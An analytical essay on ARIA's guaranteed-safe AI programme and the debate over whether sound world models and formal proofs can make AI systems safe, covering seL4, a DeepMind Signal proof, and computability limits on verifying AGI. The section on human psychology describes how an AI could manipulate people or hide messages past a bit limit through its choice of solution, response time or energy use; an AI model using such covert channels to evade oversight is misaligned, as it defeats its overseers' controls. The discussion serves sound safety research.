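Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code also took about 27 person-years, a rate of roughly 340 lines per person per year. Ammann's cybersecurity teams typically have two to four people and spend six weeks building and verifying software before each attack. At seL4's pace, a team of four would verify about 160 lines in that time. Ammann is betting that AI can remove most of this labour. Her evidence includes a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, on which general-purpose models wrote verified programs for 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny but only 27 per cent in Lean. The benchmark supplied the specifications,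 so it did not test whether the models could work out what a program should do.

### What remains outside a software proof

Ammann limits her claim to what she calls "pure cyber", attacks that work by sending bits to running code. She excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, corrupt software before it reaches the user or measure a machine's physical behaviour. She estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect code would leave most of that cost in place. An administrator's mistake in the firewall's approved list would count as bad configuration, so her claim would not cover it.

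Her example projects also show how much engineers leave out when they make a specification precise enough to prove.

| Proposed component | What the proof would establish | What it would assume |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a WireGuard network | Only authorised devices can learn about and reach each resource | Each device's identity is genuine, and the encrypted tunnels work |
| SSH server, for logging in to remote machines | No message can corrupt memory or bypass the login procedure | The encryption routines and the operating system are correct |
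| TLS server, for secure web connections | Each connection follows the protocol and cannot be forced to use weaker security | The encryption routines, operating system and hardware are correct |
| Filter for an AI system's output | Every output passes through the required checks | The checks themselves can recognise a harmful output |

The last of these comes closest to the programme's original purpose. A proof could establish that an AI system cannot bypass the filter, which would be valuable, but not that the filter can recognise dangerous advice, because that depends on what the words mean to readers.

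Hardware also needs a world model. Manufacturers usually describe how a processor behaves in long manuals written in ordinary language. According to Ammann, ambiguities in these manuals become apparent when two processors behave differently. Some attacks exploit physical effects that the manuals leave out. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. A proof that assumes memory changes only when a program writes to it does not apply to a chip with this weakness.

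A processor is easier to model than a supply chain because its designers built it to follow definite rules, and engineers can run the same instruction millions of times and compare the results with their model. Nobody can rerun a pandemic to see whether a different plan would have delivered more vaccine. Attackers and users are harder to model than either. Modellers can assume that an attacker may send any message, so they do not have to predict what attackers will do, but they still have to decide what else an attacker can reach. The journalist Cade Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

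### Results so far

The strongest recent evidence for AI-assisted verification comes from outside the programme. In 2026, Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify the encryption code in the Signal messaging app. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* explains that the agents first wrote formal definitions of how an Arm processor's instructions and memory work, and how Linux runs a program. They then wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol and 5.3 million more to show that the compiled program behaves as specified. Because the proof covers the compiled program, it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct, but it does rely on the definitions of the processor and Linux, which are in effect its world model.

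The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* reports that the project took four weeks. When the researchers tried the method on older versions of Signal, the proofs failed and exposed security flaws that Signal's developers had already fixed. This is a good sign, because too weak a specification might have missed those flaws. The proof covers only part of the app, and one of the researchers said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could handle all the world's software. The project also supports Dalrymple's prediction that AI companies would develop many of the abilities he had planned to fund.

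ARIA's own cybersecurity projects are at an earlier stage. It is spending £22m on eight of them, having first expected to fund three to six teams. If they began on 1 September as planned, the red team's first attacks were due in mid-October and its second in December. ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders should eventually be able to examine what each team proved and what it assumed.

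As of early October 2026, the application projects had published interviews, descriptions of possible uses and an open-source modelling library. They had not published a proof about a working physical system, a measured benefit from a pilot or a verified component that had withstood the red team's testing. The programme still has until late 2027 to deliver these. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but as of May had not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027.

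## The dispute over whether a sound model can be built

Critics and defenders have argued since 2024 about whether anyone can build a model of a physical system that is both sound and narrow enough to be useful. Most discuss guaranteed-safe AI in general, of which ARIA's programme is one example. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) criticised *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and an earlier paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, as did Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Ammann answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She was already working on ARIA's programme, but she defended the approach as a whole and mentioned ARIA's modelling language only in a footnote.

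The critics' objections apply directly to Dalrymple's original plan for a gatekeeper in the physical world, and less to the software projects that ARIA has funded since 2026.

### Simplified models

Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about symbols, so any guarantee will cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He cites self-driving cars as evidence. Lives depend on these cars, companies have spent heavily on them, and engineers formally verify some of their software, yet no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Dickson would expect several such proofs to exist already if they were remotely practical, because they would be worth a great deal of money.

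Ammann agrees that every model is imperfect, but replies that a model only has to be sound, not exact. If it allows everything that can happen in reality, its missing detail does no harm.

A car's stopping distance illustrates the strength and limits of this reply. A car travelling at speed *v* that slows at a constant rate *a* stops after *v*²/2*a*. At 20 metres per second, a car that can always slow by at least 5 metres per second every second will stop within 40 metres, so the modeller does not need to know the exact grip of its tyres. On ice, however, the rate might be only 1, and the car would need 200 metres. A model that allows for ice is sound but would make the car keep 200 metres from the vehicle in front all year round, while a model that leaves ice out would allow a 40-metre gap but be false when the road is icy.

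Hatfield-Dodds criticised this weakness in a comment on Ammann's article, calling it "risible" to claim that "non-vacuous" sound models are feasible, meaning models narrow enough to be useful. Engineers can sometimes get round the problem by measuring more. If a sensor shows that the road is well above freezing, the car can use the shorter distance. But the guarantee then depends on the sensor being right and the road being free of oil. Each extra condition makes the model more useful but adds an assumption that could be false. Whether a good compromise exists depends on the domain, so neither side can settle the dispute with a general argument.

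Ammann also points out that any strategy for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an auditor who reads "the car can always slow by at least 5" can ask whether that holds on ice, whereas someone who tests the car on a thousand journeys may never write down what weather they assumed. But modellers can state only the assumptions they know they are making.

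Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, responded to Dickson's point about the lack of examples. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expected proofs to become more necessary as attackers grew much more powerful, and easier to produce as AI systems got much better at mathematics.

### The table-tennis robot

Ammann used the table-tennis robot to show that a model can leave out most physical detail. The robot's simulation represented the bat's rubber with three extra springs.

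A rough calculation supports part of her point. A table is 2.74 metres long, so a robot that hits the ball from its own end and aims at the middle of the opponent's half is aiming about 2.06 metres away. If we ignore the net, spin and air resistance and assume the same time in the air, the ball will still land in that half if its speed is up to a third above or below the prediction. The designers therefore didn't need an exact model of rubber.

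A guarantee would need a proof that the error never exceeds a third, and Ammann acknowledges that the springs had no certified error bound. The designers fitted the springs to data, which may include few balls that hit the edge of the bat and none that hit worn rubber. Such errors are tolerable in the robot because a bad stroke loses one point. A player who misjudges one ball in 20 can still win most matches, but the same error rate would be unacceptable in a controller for a hospital ventilator.

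The runtime monitor that Ammann suggested would act too late to save the stroke, because it can detect the error only after the ball has left the bat. Monitoring suits slower processes, where the backup has time to act.

The example shows that engineers can predict a poorly understood contact well enough for skilled play. Dickson accepts that models can give useful estimates, such as how likely a drone is to crash, but doubts that they can give anything stronger.

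### Whether physics can supply the model

Dickson also wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Omohundro disagreed in the comments under Dickson's post, citing physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. Each branch of engineering has its own simpler models, which experiments and formal arguments connect to the underlying physics.

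Another commenter objected that these connections are much looser than Omohundro implied. Engineers make different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and often rely on measurements instead of deriving their models from more fundamental physics. Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict in detail how it freezes under pressure. A different commenter agreed with Omohundro about the physics, arguing that a hypothetical computer with unlimited processing power would calculate the right freezing point. But he thought the critics were probably right about formal verification.

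That concession seems correct. Knowing the fundamental laws is not enough to give engineers a proven error bound for a model of a pump or a road surface. They would also need a chain of proofs from those laws to the model, as at level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. Omohundro mentioned chemists who are writing parts of their subject in the proof language Lean, which is a start.

### Initial conditions

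Even with a perfect set of laws, predicting a system's behaviour requires knowing its starting state. Dickson argued that people cannot measure this state well enough for the threats that matter most, because many of them involve human bodies and minds. In 2024, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain after several years of work, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

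Ammann replied that complete initial data is essential only for a deterministic model that makes exact predictions. A model that includes randomness and unknowns can start from a range of states and often only has to show that some quantity stays below a limit.

Omohundro illustrated the same idea with a weight on a spring. Its energy is

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

where *m* is the mass, *v* the speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from rest. Without friction, the energy stays constant. Neither term can be negative, so *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). If *k* is 200 newtons per metre and the energy is at most 4 joules, the weight will never move more than 20 centimetres from rest. An engineer can prove this for all future time without knowing where the weight is now or which way it is moving.

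A commenter answered that complex systems built from neural networks are very unlikely to have such neat simplifications. Omohundro agreed that nobody could predict their behaviour in detail, but thought that engineers could impose constraints and prove that the systems obeyed them.

Omohundro and Ammann's argument is stronger for many engineered systems. The batteries in the earlier grid example needed only limits on the starting frequency and the power imbalance. Dickson's objection is much stronger when small differences that nobody can measure decide whether someone is harmed. Even for the spring, the proof fails if a passer-by can push the weight, so the modellers still have to know everything that can add energy.

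Dickson expected any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann thought short periods could be enough, because operators can approve an AI for a limited time and switch to a safe mode afterwards unless the AI passes verification again. This is practical for a factory that can pause, but a power grid would need a backup controller.

### The Mars lander

Dickson's main example of successful verification came from NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that bugs would not make the lander's software fail. This did not prove that the rover would land safely, because the proof did not cover the parachute or the ground, and a short circuit or faulty transistor could still have stopped the computer.

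About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

Ammann accepts that today's verified systems are simpler than the ones she has in mind and that verifying them takes a lot of work. She replies that AI will make formal models easier to build, and that securing software alone would still be very valuable.

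The lander is good evidence that a proof about software gives little assurance about a physical mission. It is weaker evidence that a wider proof is impossible, because PropCheck's users didn't attempt one. ARIA's newer projects also fit within what Dickson recommends, since he wants engineers to keep verifying the code that runs power plants and water treatment works. One participant in the thread under Ammann's article welcomed better software security but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda". Another replied that AI companies need that security to stop hostile states from stealing their most powerful models.

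The difficulty of modelling the world can also arise when verifying software. A commenter under Dickson's post, who strongly supports verified software, asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. Every message the program sends might look harmless, so a proof that rules out damage would have to include the code of every system the program might contact.

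Omohundro's approach avoids much of this difficulty by verifying the systems that need protection. If the owner of the database proves that no incoming message can corrupt it, nobody has to prove that every program on the internet is harmless. ARIA's cybersecurity projects take the same approach. This approach leaves old, unverified servers exposed, and Omohundro expected the transition to verified systems to be dangerous.

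### DNA synthesis

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed DNA synthesis machines that come with proofs of safety. Dickson argued that to prove a new sequence harmless, researchers would need to simulate its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

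Omohundro replied that they had misread it. A biosafety board would decide which sequences were safe, and the proof would show only that the machine would not make any others. Ammann's answer does involve biology. She wrote that to show a virus cannot infect people, researchers need to check only whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, and could ignore the rest of the body.

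| | Omohundro's list | Ammann's protein check |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof would show | The machine makes only sequences on the list | No protein in the virus can help it enter a human cell |
| What people must establish separately | Every sequence on the list is safe | The model covers every way a virus could enter a cell |
| What it would wrongly block | New and harmless sequences that the board has not reviewed | Some useful gene therapies, as Ammann acknowledges |

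Both replies show that Dickson was wrong to think a guarantee requires simulating a body. Omohundro's version is more feasible because the machine only has to compare strings of letters, but it leaves the difficult biological judgement to the board. Ammann's version would answer more of the biological question, but she says it is beyond current capabilities. It also concerns infection, whereas Dickson had mentioned other ways a sequence could do harm, such as someone inserting it directly into a person's cells.

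Hatfield-Dodds had posed the related problem of writing a biology laboratory specification that blocks dangerous outcomes without blocking legitimate research. A list of approved sequences would block some legitimate research, because researchers often need sequences that nobody has made before.

### From properties to reality

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs by generating random inputs and looking for one that breaks a stated rule. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguished four levels of description for a system, with a substantial gap between each level and the next. A hospital drug pump can illustrate them.

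| Level | Example | What could go wrong before the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The patient never receives more than 10 milligrams in an hour | The specification limits the wrong quantity |
| Specification | The pump delivers at most 10 millilitres in an hour | The program breaks the limit |
| Implementation | The program that runs the motor | The drug in the bag is stronger than the designers assumed |
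| Reality | The drug that enters the patient | |

A proof can show that a drug pump's program meets its specification. If each millilitre contains 1 milligram of the drug, meeting the specification also keeps the hourly dose within its limit. But if a nurse attaches a bag of double strength, the verified pump can give the patient 20 milligrams in an hour instead of 10.

Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI would add the drug's strength to a world model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the model matches the hospital. He would prefer engineers to spend their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not be a problem.

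Hatfield-Dodds is right that the gap remains, but moving it can be useful. Once the model contains a variable for the drug's strength, a pharmacist can see that the proof assumes 1 milligram per millilitre and can arrange for the pump to scan each bag. A formal model can also combine dozens of threats that engineers would struggle to consider together. Neither formal modelling nor threat modelling helps if nobody considers that the pump might be given the wrong bag. A good threat-modelling exercise is therefore the natural way to decide what the world model should contain, and the two methods compete less than he suggests.

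Omohundro replied under Ammann's article that every engineering discipline already simplifies a complicated world. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong assurance about how their chips will behave. He also argued that powerful AI systems will find and exploit every weakness, so a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe. That may be a good reason to want proofs, but it does not make a sound model easier to build.

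Hatfield-Dodds also considers the weights of AI models "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for existing verification tools, and a proof that treats the model's rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the real program. Ammann largely agrees, but says the approach does not try to prove anything about large AI models. Omohundro adds that a gatekeeper would check only the AI's plan and its proof. These replies answer the objection for large models, but not for the neural controllers the programme wants to verify.

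### The human-psychology challenge

Ammann wrote that guaranteed-safe AI is meant for systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they can "model and exploit human psychology". A commenter who had studied program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, expected the approach to fail in exactly this case. The commenter asked her to sketch a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that would stop an AI from exploiting it.

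Another commenter tried to construct an answer from Ammann's article. She had proposed that the AI prove that its solution is correct and that no other solution is. The AI could then only give the solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit, so it could not hide a message in its choice of solution. The commenter suggested treating people as safe from manipulation as long as they receive fewer than *N* bits, and limiting how often they use the AI.

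This overapproximation is ingenious because it assumes that any long message might be harmful, which avoids having to predict how people respond. But nobody knows a safe value for *N*, and the commenter who proposed the limit listed several other problems. The AI might send information through its response time or energy use, and a thousand bits in a minute might be more dangerous than a thousand bits over a year.

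The method also excludes most useful work, because few practical problems have a single correct solution. Ammann would let engineers relax the rule to a limit on how much information the AI's choice can carry. If an AI may choose any of 1,024 acceptable schedules for a power grid, each choice can carry 10 bits, and 100 choices can carry 1,000 bits. The challenger had asked what share of economically valuable work would qualify under the strict rule, but the proposed answer included no estimate.

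Ammann excludes chatbots and problems that depend on particular individuals, which leaves her open to a complaint that Hatfield-Dodds made in the same discussion. He said that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. He added that different people often make the two arguments. Ammann's best defence is that verified infrastructure would limit the damage a manipulative AI could do, even if nobody could prove that it would not manipulate its users.

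### Whether AI can build the models

Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs. But he thinks most of the difficulty lies in modelling and specification, and that experts have already spent millions of hours on the underlying science. He doubts that AI systems at the level of human experts would reduce this difficulty much, and expects major help only from a superintelligence, by which time it would be too late.

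Ammann expected AI modelling assistants to help sooner. She noted that success rates on one benchmark of formal mathematics had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. The benchmark tested proof, where Dickson already expected progress, but Ammann also cited early work in which AI wrote models as programs.

The evidence since then favours Ammann for computer systems. Google DeepMind's agents wrote the processor and Linux models for the Signal proof as well as the proof itself. Dickson's doubts remain reasonable for physical and social systems. HASH lacked usable data about supply chains, and an AI cannot work out a supplier's delivery times by reasoning if the supplier never recorded them.

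### A theorem about what no verifier can do

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a broader claim than either critic. According to his theorem, no universal algorithm can infallibly, completely and tractably certify that a "highly expressive AGI" behaves safely. An infallible verifier never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a reasonable time.

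The theorem rests on three main assumptions. The first is that the AGI is a program in a system that can express any computation. The second is that safety depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, and that some programs are safe while others are not. The third is that the verifier must give the right answer for every program.

The first part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. For any program *A*, one can write a program *B* that runs *A* and, if *A* stops, issues a dangerous command. If doing nothing counts as safe, *B* is safe exactly when *A* runs forever. A verifier that could correctly classify every such *B* could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

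Gumbau Mezquita argues that verification has limits even though real computers are finite and a verifier could try to check every state they can reach. He cites a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure, so no verifier can certify arbitrary properties across all possible finite machines. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an algorithm can decide whether a statement is true in one fixed finite structure, although the calculation may take impractically long.

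He then extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. No algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. He argues that asking a second AGI to supervise does not help, because the supervisor would need verifying too.

None of this rules out the bounded guarantees that ARIA wants. A gatekeeper can reject any action without a valid proof. This gives up completeness, since some safe actions may be rejected, but it never lets an unsafe action through if the model is sound. seL4's developers verified one particular program written in C, even though C can express any computation. Omohundro had made this point under Dickson's post, writing that engineers don't need to verify software in general because they can design systems to be verifiable. If a controller changes itself, the gatekeeper can require a new certificate before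 the new version runs.

In his conclusions, Gumbau Mezquita allows that engineers can certify narrow systems, and says that proof-carrying code and filters on an AI's actions sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. The programme's designers accept such sacrifices. His theorem would be a serious objection to a tool that claimed to certify any advanced AI from its code alone.

A system could be safe even though nobody could prove it from a given set of axioms. One defender of the approach overstated what can be proved, writing that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of any safety property a system really has. That theorem covers only statements that are true under every interpretation of the chosen axioms. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic, if a computer can list them, leave some true statements without a proof.

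An earlier paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory to argue that people cannot contain a superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), disputed popular summaries that took the Alfonseca paper to show that complex AI cannot be designed safely. CSER noted that if those summaries were right, the implications for the well-established field of formal verification would be huge.

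Dickson's objection is separate from these theorems, which concern what an algorithm can decide about a program and would hold even if every world model were perfect.

### Evidence and the meaning of "guarantee"

Some of these disagreements are about facts. In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed-safe AI "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, because less than a year had passed since *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was published, and ARIA was funding projects that should serve as tests. That defence was good in early 2025 but is weaker in October 2026, because those projects have still published no proof about a working physical system. However, ARIA also cancelled part of the original plan.

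Hatfield-Dodds has also agreed the terms of a bet with a co-author of that paper. He wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has designed a mechanical lock, formally proved that it cannot be picked, and made at least three copies. If such locks exist, the result depends on whether experts can pick one by the end of 2027. One participant remarked that much of the difficulty would be in defining "pick", so an arbiter will judge the outcome. A single lock would provide little evidence about power grids, but it would test whether anyone can prove a useful fact about a physical object that people are trying to defeat.

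A direct test of a world model would compare it with events its builders have not seen. Suppose a model allows a vaccine batch to warm by 0.2 to 0.4 degrees an hour, and a company then records 1,000 new shipments. One batch that warms faster would show that the model is unsound. If none does, the company can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar shipments would. The company could also check whether the range is narrow enough to help choose a route. People would learn more about Hatfield-Dodds's "non-vacuous" models from results like these in several domains than from further argument.

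Dickson and Ammann disagree about what the word "guarantee" should mean, which no experiment can settle. Dickson interprets advocates as promising a failure rate of 0 per cent. Ammann says this is a false choice between certainty and mere estimates, because a proof can also establish an upper bound on the probability of failure, such as 1 per cent. She is right about *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which includes such bounds. But when applied to the real system, a bound is no more reliable than the world model used to prove it.

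Hatfield-Dodds believes that none of the proposed methods guarantees safety, because safety depends on the whole social and technical setting. Some supporters also dislike the name. One called "guaranteed" a misnomer for any approach that works like slices of Swiss cheese, in which each safeguard has holes but several together offer better protection. This supporter, one of the few people in these discussions to mention ARIA's programme directly, still thought its remaining conceptual problems were easier than those of other work on AI safety.

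Two engineers could agree on every fact about the hospital pump and still disagree about whether it is "guaranteed" safe, because one means that the program never exceeds 10 millilitres an hour and the other means that no patient will receive an overdose. A nurse would learn more from a certificate with the wording "at most 10 milligrams an hour, if the bag contains 1 milligram per millilitre" than from the word "guaranteed" in either sense.
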